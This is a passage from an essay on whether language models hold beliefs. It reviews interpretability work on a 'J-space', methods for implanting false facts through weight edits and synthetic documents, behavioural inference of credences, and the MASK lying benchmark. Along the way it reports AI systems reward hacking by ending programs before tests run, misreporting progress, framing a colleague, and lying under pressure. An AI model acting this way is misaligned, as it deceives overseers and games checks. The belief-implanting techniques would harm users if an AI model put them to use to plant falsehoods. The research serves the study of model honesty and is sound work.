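The experiments on reasoning used questions with an unstated middle step. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude has to identify the animal. The lens showed "spider", although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the model changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the answer that fit the new word 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

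Swapping the middle step took effect earlier than swapping the answer itself, by about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that Claude identifies the animal first and then uses it to find the number, rather than that the direction for "spider" contains a trace of "8" and the swap changes the answer directly.

The lens is built from effects on output, so it would be surprising if its directions had no connection with what Claude says. To see whether they matter more than other parts of the hidden state, Gurnee and colleagues obtained a vector for each concept without using the lens. They split this vector into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, then repeated the swaps with each:

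| What they swapped | New item among the five most probable words | Answer to a two-step question changed to match |
|---|---|---|
| Directions from the lens | 88% | 60% |
| Part of the concept inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the concept | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The part of the concept vectors inside the J-space made up only about 6% to 7% of their variation in the first test and about 10% to 15% in the second, but it produced most of the effect. The last row suggests that the rest also acted mostly by changing the J-space in later layers.

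A model can also use a single concept for several purposes. When the researchers swapped "France" for "China", Claude answered questions about France's capital, language and continent with China's. Swaps worked less reliably across a larger set, succeeding in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. They worked best for countries and worst for number words. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

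Training a model on what it would say can also change what it does. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write about honesty and other principles when someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. They then tested it without interruptions, in cases where an agent had invented a software bug and had to summarise its progress. The model's average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 (1 is the most dishonest). Removing the lens directions for 176 words about ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, but did not change the score of the model without this training. On a second test of honesty, removing the directions for such words reversed only part of the improvement.

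Content in the J-space can still go unsaid. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to choose between outcomes with no obvious right answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, and then started its reply for it with the option it had rejected. The lens showed "BUT" immediately afterwards, yet Claude went on to argue for the rejected option 88% of the time. When the reply instead began with a factual error or a choice that clearly didn't fit the person described, Claude argued for it only 3% of the time and nearly always corrected the mistake or stopped. So Claude can continue a false statement about its own preferences more readily than one about the world, though the study did not establish what role the "BUT" played.

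### What works without the J-space

Claude also does many things without relying on the J-space, even when the relevant word is there. Gurnee and colleagues gave it passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then said a passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in its language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing in fluent Spanish, and it still noticed when a French sentence interrupted the text. The results were much the same across eight passages.

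In another task, the information did not appear in the J-space until Claude needed it to answer a question. Given text with line breaks at a regular width, Claude continues it with breaks in about the right places, which requires tracking the number of characters. The lens showed no numbers while Claude did this. When Claude was asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared and it answered 46. Swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer to 65, but the same swap had no effect on where Claude broke its lines. When Claude was asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed its answer from "F" to "S", although it never wrote the number itself.

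Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed the J-space more generally. At each position, across a range of layers, they removed the ten most active lens directions, except those for words that Claude was already likely to say next. Under the strongest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell from near perfect to near zero. The suppression hardly affected Claude's performance on multiple-choice exams or its ability to judge whether a review was positive, judge whether a sentence was grammatical, or find an answer in a passage. Results on translation, summaries, analogies, trivia questions and sonnets fell well below those of an intact Haiku 4.5.

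The contrast between multiple-choice exams and trivia resembles the difference between recognising an answer and recalling it. Suppression hurt performance on arithmetic word problems much less when Claude wrote out its working than when it had to answer immediately, presumably because it could reread the intermediate results instead of keeping them in the J-space.

These experiments suggest a different reason from Ruscio and Thompson's for why a fact may not reach the output. In the failures they describe, the right token had too little support at the end, even if a method much like the Jacobian lens could decode it earlier. The character count affects the output but is never a candidate for the next word. A probe that found either the count or "Canberra" would have found something the model didn't say, but for a different reason in each case.

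### Limits of the lens and the comparison with the brain

Gurnee and colleagues drew on global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes a small selection of its contents available to many otherwise separate processes. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, see close parallels between the global workspace and the J-space. Both have limited capacity and make the same content available for many purposes, and routine processing works without either. Dehaene and Naccache discussed the J-space study with one of its researchers while it was in progress, and some of its later analyses respond to their questions.

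One such question was whether content enters the J-space all at once, just as human perception of a faint stimulus tends to be all or nothing. Gurnee and colleagues mixed the input embeddings of two countries in varying proportions. In the early layers, the hidden state changed gradually with the mixture. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it was usually close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them. Dehaene and Naccache regard this as a step towards showing the effect they were looking for.

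They also thought that 25 active concepts was a lot, compared with the three or four items people usually hold in working memory. But several words may describe a single idea. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were present at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. With a list of 80 animals, nearly all were present when Claude had read only the first few. The lens was showing the general topic of animals, so a word's presence is weak evidence that Claude remembers reading it.

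Other differences are harder to explain away. Dehaene and Naccache's theory predicts that the brain has cells specialised for sharing information, whereas the J-space uses the same units as the rest of the model. The brain also keeps its contents active through loops, but information in a transformer passes through the layers once for each token. Later layers and later tokens may partly make up for this. Claude also lacks a lasting memory of past events. A model with access to some content can't necessarily explain its own workings. Dehaene and Naccache point to earlier Anthropic research in which a model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it had added them.

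The lens only has directions for single tokens, so an idea like "prompt injection" (hiding instructions in text that a model will read) appears as two separate words, and some abstract ideas may not appear in any recognisable form. Gurnee and colleagues have begun to extend the method to phrases. They also report that they can't make sense of some readouts or predict which tasks will depend on the J-space. The content that seems to be missing from early layers could be there without the lens detecting it.

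The lens's most serious limit for questions about belief is that it produces what Gurnee and colleagues call a bag of concepts. If it shows "spider", "legs" and "eight", the list doesn't show whether Claude is representing a claim about spiders, a denial of that claim or a question.

### Reportable content as a candidate for belief

Stich distinguishes beliefs from subdoxastic states by their access and inferential integration. The contents of the J-space have both features to some degree. Claude can name these contents when asked and can use the same concept to answer very different questions. In these respects, they resemble human beliefs more than the rest of the hidden state does.

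While Claude is only breaking lines, the character count is more like a subdoxastic state, because it guides behaviour but Claude doesn't seem to use it for anything else. When someone asks for the count, it becomes available for report and further reasoning. As in Stich's example of the enlarged pupils, the question may produce a new belief, so a correct answer about the line length isn't good evidence that Claude had a belief about it beforehand.

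The theories of belief differ on whether Claude believes the Spanish passage is French. After the swap, Claude says that the text is in French and names French authors, but continues the passage in Spanish. Someone who thinks belief depends on report and reasoning could say that Claude now believes the passage is French. A dispositionalist would also count the Spanish that Claude writes, and would probably say that Claude neither clearly believes this nor clearly fails to believe it. What people say and what they do can also conflict, but it is hard to imagine someone writing fluent Spanish while sincerely insisting that it was French.

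A model doesn't necessarily believe everything it can report and reason with, because it can also report and reason with things it only imagines or supposes. Claude had "orange" in its J-space because someone told it to think about citrus fruit, not because it took anything about oranges to be true. When Claude identifies the web-spinning animal as a spider, the content functions more like a belief, since Claude relies on it to get the answer right. But the word "spider" would look the same in the readout if Claude were only imagining one. To tell the difference, researchers would have to look at what else the model does with the content and whether the content changes in response to evidence.

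The J-space can also contain only what is currently active, so at best it holds occurrent beliefs. A fact's absence from the J-space is therefore no evidence that the model lacks a standing belief about it, since the weights may still be able to bring the fact into the J-space when a question requires it.

Over 90% of the variation in a hidden state lies outside the J-space, and a truth probe can use any of it. Researchers could split a truth direction into the part inside the J-space and the remainder, as Gurnee and colleagues did with their concept vectors, and test each part on tasks that require reasoning. If the part inside the J-space changed the model's conclusions, there would be a stronger case for calling it belief-like. If only the remainder had any effect, the probe would have found something more like the character count, which affects what Claude writes but which Claude can't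 state or use in reasoning.

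## Implanting false facts to see whether the model comes to believe them

When a probe scores "Paris is the capital of France" as true, it may be tracking the truth, common opinion or the model's belief, since all three agree about Paris. Researchers can separate them by making a model accept something false. For example, they might train it to accept that cakes should bake at 450°F, although most recipes call for about 350°F. A probe that tracks belief should then favour 450°F, while one that tracks truth or common opinion should still favour 350°F. The researchers also know exactly which claim they added, and they can compare the model with a copy that wasn't trained on it.

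The model might only recite the added claim. It would then answer "450°F" when someone asked for the temperature, but it might still write recipes for 350°F and would probably back down if someone objected. A model that believed the claim should also rely on it in recipes and kitchen advice, and defend it against a weak objection.

### Editing one fact in the weights

The first well-known attempts changed the weights directly. In 2022 Meng and colleagues first searched for where a model stores a fact. They gave it text such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and scrambled the input embeddings of the tower's name, so that the model no longer answered "Paris". They then restored individual hidden states from the undisturbed run to see which ones brought "Paris" back. The search pointed to feed-forward layers around the middle of the model, at the last token of the name, so they edited the weights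 there.

The made-up network with four weights, in its original form, shows how such an edit works. It turns France (1, 1) into Paris (2, 0) and Italy (1, −1) into Rome (0, 2). To get Rome for France, the output for (1, 1) has to change by (0, 2) − (2, 0) = (−2, 2). Both of France's numbers are 1, so we can split each change equally between two weights:

| Weight | Before | Change | After |
|---|---|---|---|
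| First input to first output | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Second input to first output | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| First input to second output | 1 | +1 | 2 |
| Second input to second output | −1 | +1 | 0 |

France now gives (0, 2), which is Rome, and Italy still gives Rome. But suppose the network also had Spain as (1, 0) and Madrid as (1, 1). Before the edit it answered Madrid for Spain, but now it answers Rome, because Spain's vector overlaps with France's. This kind of overlap is useful when it carries an edit over to a new wording of the question about France. AlphaEdit, a later method, limits these unwanted changes by changing the weights only in directions that a large sample of other text does not use.

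In real models, editing one fact changes some related outputs but not others. One of the successes was Budding's example, in which an edit placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin and the model's output then put the Brandenburg Gate on the way to it.

Hase and colleagues found that the search results were almost no help in predicting which layer would be best to edit, and that edits in other places worked about as well. This can happen because every layer adds to the same hidden state, so a strong enough addition in one layer can outweigh what another contributes.

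### Twenty-four false facts and three ways to implant them

An edit of this kind links one subject to one object, whereas a belief about baking has consequences for ovens, recipes and burns. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, therefore tried to implant whole stories. They wrote 24 false facts in four grades of plausibility, two of which depend on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends:

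| Grade | Number of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance (in reality, the square) |
| Subtle | 5 | Children dream only in black and white until the age of three or four |
| Event before the cutoff | 5 | In 2022 Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution |
| Event after the cutoff | 5 | Syria's government swiftly crushed the uprising of December 2024 |

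The claim about cakes is one of the egregious facts. For each fact, the researchers had a several-paragraph description of a world in which it is true. In the one for the cake claim, professional bakers also use frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract.

They implanted the facts one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, using three methods. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 sets of instructions meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the most effective. For weight editing, they broke each description into single-sentence claims and applied AlphaEdit. For training on synthetic documents, language models wrote 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other texts that presented the fact as true, and the researchers trained Llama to predict them, along with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The synthetic documents were about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens in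 total, and cost about $80 per fact.

### The cake in recipes, budgets and arguments

Slocum and colleagues first measure generality, which is whether the model uses the fact where it is relevant but nobody has mentioned it. For the false fact about cake, they had the model write code for a smart oven, answer questions about temperature safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The estimate depends on the fact only indirectly, because baking temperature affects how long an oven lasts. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out responses that did not clearly fit either.

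Models used most of the false facts in all three kinds of task, whether the facts were in their prompt or in documents they were trained on, though less reliably when the facts were egregious. Models trained only on English documents also gave the same false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. Weight editing mostly failed. It works best with short subjects and objects, but a claim such as "the amendment passed by 52% to 48%" is too short to identify the amendment, and a longer sentence blurs the vectors that the edit relies on.

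Models trained on 40,000 paraphrases of one description did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but they did much worse on tasks that required them to apply the implanted fact.

The second measure is robustness to challenge. Slocum and colleagues told each model "You were just finetuned on something false", and instructed it to answer from common sense and first principles. In other tests, they asked it to find the error in a text that stated the implanted fact, or had a second model argue against the fact over four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the false fact. When shown the false result of the Kansas vote and asked what was wrong with it, the prompted model correctly replied that 59% of voters had rejected the amendment. The model trained on documents objected to a detail about a six-week abortion ban and repeated that the amendment had passed.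 Trained models continued to affirm most facts in most of these tests, but were less reliable on the egregious ones.

More reasoning made little difference either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six of the facts in Qwen3 32B, which can reason in writing before it answers, and encouraged it to look for contradictions. In one case it noted that 350°F is common advice for cakes, compared the two temperatures and chose the implanted 450°F. Models changed position during their reasoning in at most 10% of cases. They may not have learned to question themselves this way, so the result is only moderate evidence that they firmly believed the implanted facts.

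A believer should respond to good evidence, so refusing to give way is not always a sign of belief. The trained models abandoned the false fact much more often when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the true one. A search result that supported the falsehood moved an unaltered Llama about as easily in the other direction, so most implanted facts were about as resistant to contrary evidence as the knowledge they replaced.

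### Pretending to believe

A model could pass these tests by pretending to believe the false claim about hot ovens. Slocum and colleagues checked this by instructing an unaltered Llama to pretend that a false fact was true. It did well on ordinary questions. But when a wrong answer would cause real harm, it went back to the true fact much more often than the trained models did, at least for the subtle false facts and those about events before the cutoff.

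This is close to the test Friedman and Duede wanted for telling belief from acceptance, in which the stakes change but the evidence does not. Someone who merely accepts a claim for practical purposes should drop it when acting on it becomes dangerous. The trained models mostly kept to the implanted claims, which makes those claims look more like beliefs.

By contrast, when Slocum and colleagues trained Llama on conversations that instructed it to pretend a fact was true, the model did not keep treating the fact as true after the instructions were removed. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role without changing its ordinary answers.

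### Hidden states of implanted facts

The third measure is whether a model's hidden states for the implanted fact resemble those for true statements. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on the hidden states that 200 true and false statements of general knowledge produced in the 35th layer of each altered model. The cake implant counts as successful only if the probe scores 450°F as true and 350°F as false. Most implanted facts passed, apart from the most egregious, whether the researchers had implanted them with documents or a prompt.

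Prompting's success on the probe is a reason to interpret the probe's scores cautiously. Prompted models often rejected the same facts when challenged, so the probe was probably detecting the answer that the prompt called for, as other truth probes did on "opposite day". Telling the models that they had learned something false also lowered the probe's scores more for prompted facts than for trained ones.

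A stricter test looked for any direction that separates implanted falsehoods from truths. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts that the model already knew. They trained a new kind of probe on 59 of these 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each fact. They included implanted truths to keep the probe from simply detecting recent training. The probe identified most of the falsehoods that document training had implanted, but it missed all the false events set after the cutoff and three of the five set before it.

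The false facts that escaped detection were also the easiest to implant. A model's training data contains nothing about events after its cutoff, so a false report about them doesn't contradict anything the model has learned, and one would expect it to look like any other report. The cake and the gravity law are harder cases because the model had already learned the correct facts.

To see how a probe told the two groups apart, Slocum and colleagues compared its direction with the features of a sparse autoencoder. Among the 20 features that matched most strongly, a negative value means that the feature counts towards "implanted falsehood" and a positive one that it counts towards "true":

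| What the feature responds to | Match with the probe |
|---|---|
| False claims about geography and history | −0.36 |
| Conspiracy theories and unsupported claims | −0.29 |
| Hypothetical scenarios, such as a snail crawling around the moon | −0.26 |
| Things that are normal or typical | 0.34 |
| Labels such as "true" and "false" | 0.33 |
| Cautious or conventional choices | 0.31 |

The features for normal and conventional things may have little to do with truth. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web text does, and the probe may have learned to detect that tone. The feature for hypotheticals is more relevant to belief, because believing a claim differs from supposing it. Its match suggests that the model represents some implanted facts partly as suppositions, though the match was only the 14th strongest.

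In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) used the Jacobian lens to look for signs of disbelief. They trained each copy of Qwen3 8B on documents about one false fact, then measured how strongly words such as "false" and "mistaken" showed up in the lens while the copy wrote about that fact. These words were much weaker for the implanted fact than for false facts the copy had not been trained on, so the training had not just made it credulous about everything.

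However, the training had made the model somewhat more credulous. Sutradhar and Roger also measured how readily models called things real or fictional, including Hogwarts and an invented river. The copies trained on a single false fact had become worse at telling real things from made-up ones, so the training had changed more than their belief about one subject.

### The gravity law that a model uses and rejects

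In Slocum and colleagues' study, some models accepted an implanted fact in one setting and rejected it in another. After training on documents about an inverse-cube law of gravity, Llama used the law to solve physics problems. The law even affected its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when asked to criticise a text that stated the law, Llama could identify it as false.

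Doubling the distance between two bodies reduces the gravity between them to a quarter of its strength under the true law and to an eighth under the implanted one. A model that uses the figure of an eighth in a calculation but rejects it in a review can't be relying on one consistent view of gravity.

People do something similar. A physics student may pass an exam on Newton's laws and still expect a moving object outside class to stop once nothing pushes it. In 1982, David Lewis wrote that he used to think Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and the two were roughly parallel. He used different beliefs in different situations and never put all three together. Philosophers call such beliefs compartmentalised or fragmented.

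H. H. Price described a related condition, "half-belief", in which someone acts on a proposition in some circumstances and disregards it in others. A traveller may laugh at superstition over dinner and still refuse a hotel room numbered 13. Half-belief involves weaker commitment, while a compartmentalised believer can be fully confident in each setting. Llama's behaviour fits compartmentalised belief better, since it uses the false law without hesitation in one task and rejects it in another. On Schwitzgebel's view, either would be in-between believing.

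Unlike Llama, Lewis revised his beliefs when he noticed the conflict, and concluded that the street and the railway both run roughly north-east to south-west. Llama can also detect the conflict, but its weights stay the same, so it can go back to the cube law in the next conversation.

The request to criticise may also explain part of the result, since it implies that the text contains a mistake. But the model trained on the Kansas story received a similar request and still defended the main claim. The difference is probably that Llama had already learned the true law of gravity from a vast amount of text, and this knowledge survived training on 40,000 documents. Slocum and colleagues found that, on most of their tests, how improbable a false fact was to Llama before this training explained about 60% of the variation in how well it took hold. For the egregious facts, then, the model seems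 to have learned the false answer while keeping the true one, and the task determines which it gives.

Sutradhar and Roger deliberately produced a more extreme version of this. They wanted a single model that would accept any fact placed inside a special tag in its prompt, so they trained Qwen3 8B on documents about thousands of false facts, putting each document's fact in the tag. They then tested it on facts it had never seen. On simple questions, the original model relied on the fact without citing the prompt in 9% of responses. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

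When the tag contained a false fact, words for falsehood were no stronger in the lens than they were for true facts. But the researchers had chosen a training rate at which the model accepted a fact only while it was in the tag. For example, one test fact was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. If that fact were removed from the tag, the model should again give Ottawa as the capital.

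People can't adopt and drop beliefs in this way. The model also gave up the facts under repeated objections more often than models trained on documents about each fact did. Further training that penalised any mention of the prompt raised the scores, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that this may only have taught the model not to reveal its source. When they say that a model believes a fact, they mean only that it behaves as if it does.

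### Whether an implanted belief guides later learning

A person's beliefs affect what they learn from new experiences. Someone who thinks a shopkeeper gives away bruised fruit will not conclude from taking some home that they themselves are a thief. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether implanted claims affect what a model learns in the same way. Their results count against the idea that passing Slocum and colleagues' behavioural tests is enough to show that a model believes a claim.

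They studied reward hacking, in which a model in training gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, such as by ending a program before the tests can run. Models that learn to do this can start behaving badly in unrelated situations, for example by framing a colleague. Earlier research had found that if the training instructions say that exploiting the tests is acceptable in this case, the model still learns to do it, but the bad behaviour doesn't spread.

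Jose and Stastny tried to achieve the same effect by implanting the idea in advance. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents explaining that reward hacking helps developers find and fix flaws. This was ten times as much text as Slocum and colleagues used for each fact. On tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues, the model expressed the implanted view far more often than before, applied it to related questions and defended it in debate. Jose and Stastny then trained the model to exploit coding tests.

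The bad behaviour spread anyway, and it was worse than in models without the documents. Final scores, where higher means worse, were between 0.37 and 0.55 in training runs with the implanted view and between 0.25 and 0.36 in those without it. The documents had already raised one of the ten component scores before any coding practice, but the difference remained when Jose and Stastny excluded that component. Putting the same idea in the instructions kept the scores about as low as in models that never learned to exploit the tests.

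In another experiment, Jose and Stastny trained models on documents that associated reward hacking with particular ethical opinions. Models that later learned to hack adopted those opinions. They conclude that such training can add an association but has trouble overriding an existing one, such as the link between cheating and being a bad agent. This resembles the gravity result, where the model still had the old knowledge after learning the new.

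Calling the implanted view shallow may still be premature. An instruction is in the model's context every time it practises on a coding problem, but a view stored in the weights may not become active then. The instruction would then work because it is active during practice, and the stored view could be a standing belief that never became occurrent. The implanted claim was also partly a value judgement, whereas Slocum and colleagues had tested only factual claims. Researchers could check the first explanation by looking for the implanted view in the model's hidden states while it practises.

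### The same kind of state as pre-trained knowledge

Slocum and colleagues measure depth of belief by how closely an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in pre-training. This measure leaves open whether the pre-trained facts are beliefs. If a model carries the information that Paris is the capital of France without believing it, a perfect implant only adds more information of the same kind. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that checking whether an implant has worked takes essentially the same techniques as finding out what an unaltered model believes, and that implanted facts raise the same worries about role-play and context.

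The objection is strongest against the third measure, which only compares some hidden states with others. It is weaker against generality. Using one claim in oven code, safety rules and a maintenance budget is an example of what Stich calls inferential integration, and it would count as evidence that an unaltered model believed the claim. The harm test doesn't depend on the comparison either. These results give a dispositionalist some reason to say that the model believes the more plausible facts, whatever we decide about Paris.

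Hofweber and colleagues could accept all of this and still deny that the model believes the implanted facts. Training on synthetic documents rewards the model for predicting their text, which here is false by design, so it doesn't give the resulting state the aim of being true. On their view, the state might still count as a belief if Llama's earlier training on human feedback had already given its answers that aim, but these experiments don't test whether it had.

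Models also acquire these facts differently from how people learn at their best. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. When asked, the model recognised that such documents were untrustworthy, but training on them still implanted all but the egregious facts about as well as training without the notice. Changing the credibility of the people and institutions quoted in the documents also made little difference. If this insensitivity to the quality of a source counts against calling the implanted facts beliefs, it may also count against calling pre-trained knowledge belief, because the model acquired that knowledge by predicting text too.

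## Inferring beliefs from behaviour and telling lies from errors

Researchers who implant a fact in a model know which belief to look for, but they don't know in advance what a model believes about an unfamiliar patient's kidneys. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, therefore infer beliefs from behaviour. If a model has a degree of belief about something, that belief should affect every answer that depends on it, so an observer who infers the belief from some of the answers should be able to predict the others.

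### One belief behind sixteen answers

One of their patients is a 70-year-old man who reports neither diabetes nor high blood pressure. Smolin and Wilder put 16 questions to a model about whether he has chronic kidney disease. Three ask how likely it is, as a number, as a range of probabilities, or in words from "very unlikely" to "very likely". One asks whether he should have a screening test. The other 12 also ask for a decision, but on stated terms:

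- Four tell the model to screen him if the probability of disease is at least 5%, 10%, 20% or 33.3%.
- Four offer a bet that wins 19, 9, 4 or 2 points if he has the disease and loses 1 point if he doesn't.
- Four state that missing a real case costs 19, 9, 4 or 2 times as much as screening a healthy person.

The bets match the screening thresholds. Suppose the model's degree of belief is 0.15. The bet that wins 9 points has an expected gain of 0.15 × 9 − 0.85 × 1 = 0.5 points, so the model should accept it. It should also screen the man when the threshold is 10%. The model should reject the bet that wins 4 points, because it has an expected loss, and should not screen the man when the threshold is 20%.

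Real answers vary from one attempt to the next, so Smolin and Wilder predict the chance of each answer. For a yes-or-no decision, their equation amounts to this:

log-odds of yes = steepness × (log-odds of the belief − log-odds of the tipping point)

The log-odds of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). The tipping point is the degree of belief at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, and the steepness measures how sharply its answers change around that point. Smolin and Wilder estimate both from the model's answers about other patients. With a belief of 0.15, tipping points that match the instructions, and two invented values for steepness, the equation gives:

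| Instructed threshold | Points won in the matching bet | Expected gain | Chance of yes (steepness 4) | Chance of yes (steepness 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 2.00 | 99% | 77% |
| 10% | 9 | 0.50 | 86% | 61% |
| 20% | 4 | −0.25 | 20% | 41% |
| 33.3% | 2 | −0.55 | 2% | 26% |

An observer uses the equation in reverse, to infer the model's belief from its answers. If the model answers yes at 5% and 10% but no at 20% and 33.3%, its belief is probably between 10% and 20%, and it should state a probability in that range when asked.

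The equation is deliberately restrictive. A higher belief must always make a "yes" answer more likely, and the probabilities a model states must average to its belief. Without such limits, one number could encode any set of answers, and a good fit would provide no evidence about belief.

### How well one number predicts the rest

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three areas. The first involved patients from an American health survey. The second was Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. The models read the game from one player's point of view and judged whether another player was a werewolf. In the third, they predicted which of two conditions in a social-science experiment would produce the higher average result.

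They fitted the equation on some cases and tested it on others, predicting the 13 decisions from the three reports of likelihood, and the reports from the decisions. Their main measure, concordance, is the share of pairs of cases that the predictions rank in the right order, so guessing would score 0.5. For the most capable models, concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95, and the inferred belief explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. The weaker models did much worse. Allowing each case two hidden numbers instead of one didn't improve the predictions.

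An observer might predict answers well here just by learning how a model tends to answer each question. Smolin and Wilder therefore also fitted the equation without one kind of instruction in an area, then predicted the answers to it. Predictions for the most capable models were still accurate, while those for weaker models lost much more accuracy.

By itself, the stated probability was a good measure of belief. In the best models, it had over 90% of the predictive success of all the other answers combined. In weak models, it measured belief less accurately, and that belief was only loosely related to what the models decided.

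Weaker models also often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to recommend screening on equivalent terms, although Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could make this reasonable. The difference largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose tipping points they compared in detail. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even the weaker models have something like degrees of belief but don't hold them as probabilities. A nurse might similarly be good at telling which patients are at greater risk but bad at estimating each patient's risk as a percentage.

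### What coherent answers leave open

Herrmann and Levinstein decided in 2024 to look for beliefs inside models partly because they thought models' behaviour was too limited to reveal them. Researchers can pay people for accurate forecasts. Under one scheme, someone who reports a probability *x* receives 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − *x*² dollars if it doesn't. A person whose credence is 0.15 can expect 87.25 cents for reporting 0.15, but only 86.25 cents for reporting 0.05. Such payments, like the winnings from a bet, are of little use with a model.

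Smolin and Wilder's bets are imaginary too, but their method doesn't require the model to want the points. The prompt supplies the aim, and the method tests whether the model pursues it in line with a single estimate. So for models that follow instructions well, text alone provides much more evidence about belief than Herrmann and Levinstein expected. But they also wanted to look inside models to detect deception, and that reason still holds. If a model consistently overstated the patient's risk, its 16 answers would be perfectly consistent with each other, and the observer would infer the overstated figure.

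A sceptic can accept all the predictions and still deny that the model believes anything, as Smolin and Wilder acknowledge. A hospital calculator that computes a risk score from a patient's details and compares it with a threshold would do extremely well on the kidney questions, but few people would say it has beliefs about the patient. Unlike the calculator, the language models handle three unrelated subjects with one set of weights, and an interpretationist, who judges by behaviour, can count that in their favour. But human beliefs explain much more behaviour than one-off decisions about yes-or-no questions.

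Chalmers thinks there are several notions of belief and that disputes about which is the real one are at least partly verbal. The calculator might satisfy the least demanding notion. He also argues that describing a system in terms of belief-like states is useful even when someone could predict its output from its computations, because the description can give reasons for an action and show what different cases have in common.

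Smolin and Wilder also prompted the models to reason before answering, so a model may have estimated the man's risk from scratch each time and arrived at similar figures. Those estimates would be similar occurrent beliefs, which need not all belong to the same believer.

### Whose belief it is

Smolin and Wilder tested how much a model's estimates depend on its reasoning in a particular conversation. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about 30 cases in each area. For each case, they saved five separate passages of reasoning, then asked for a probability five times after each passage. If the answers for one patient averaged 0.10 after one passage and 0.25 after another, the same weights would have produced different estimates for that patient depending on the reasoning.

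This happened to a considerable extent. On average, about half of the variation in a case's probabilities came from which passage the answer followed. In a larger experiment with all 16 questions, answers that followed the same passage generally predicted one another better than answers that followed different passages. But answers that followed different passages still helped predict one another, so conversations on the same model also have a good deal in common.

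In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) compare candidates for the thing that has the belief. The simplest is the trained model, but Chalmers objects that the model is an abstract function, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves very differently in different contexts. The hardware is a poor candidate because a company may process one message of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, and one machine may handle many conversations at once. Philosophers have tended to favour the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation on whatever machines are available.

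A service may also switch to a different model halfway through a conversation. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers therefore prefers the thread, which survives the switch because the second model continues from the text so far. He attributes "quasi-beliefs" to entities of this kind.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that each step of a conversation is too weakly connected to the next for any lasting subject to exist. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention passes on much more than the words. When Llama 3 70B processes the 101st token of a text, it can draw on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. But the model could recompute all these numbers from the transcript and its weights, so Birch could answer that they add no new connection.

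Beckmann and Butlin also propose that the believer might be a persona, either within one conversation or across many conversations with the same model. They point to cases where training a model to write insecure code led it to adopt a broadly "evil" character in unrelated situations. The branching experiment can't test this proposal because it didn't vary the persona. The scripted argument between two copies of Gemma gives the proposal some support, since the truth probe's scores changed with the speaker within a single conversation.

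### Lies and errors in the MASK benchmark

Someone who states a mistaken belief makes an error, while a liar says something they don't believe. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know what the speaker believes as well as what is true. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, intending someone to believe the statement.

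One of their examples concerns the American poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. A model might answer the question of whether it was above 5% in four ways:

| Belief | Statement under pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Honest and accurate |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | Lie |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | Honest error |
| Not above 5% | Above 5% | Lie, although the statement is true |

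MASK contains 1,500 such tests, of which 1,000 are public. Each has a prompt that pressures the model to say something false, for instance by having it write for a campaign group that wants poverty to look rare. In a separate conversation, the researchers ask the model about the same fact without that pressure. MASK compares two statements by the model, whereas Liu and colleagues' category of "deception" compared an answer with a probe's output.

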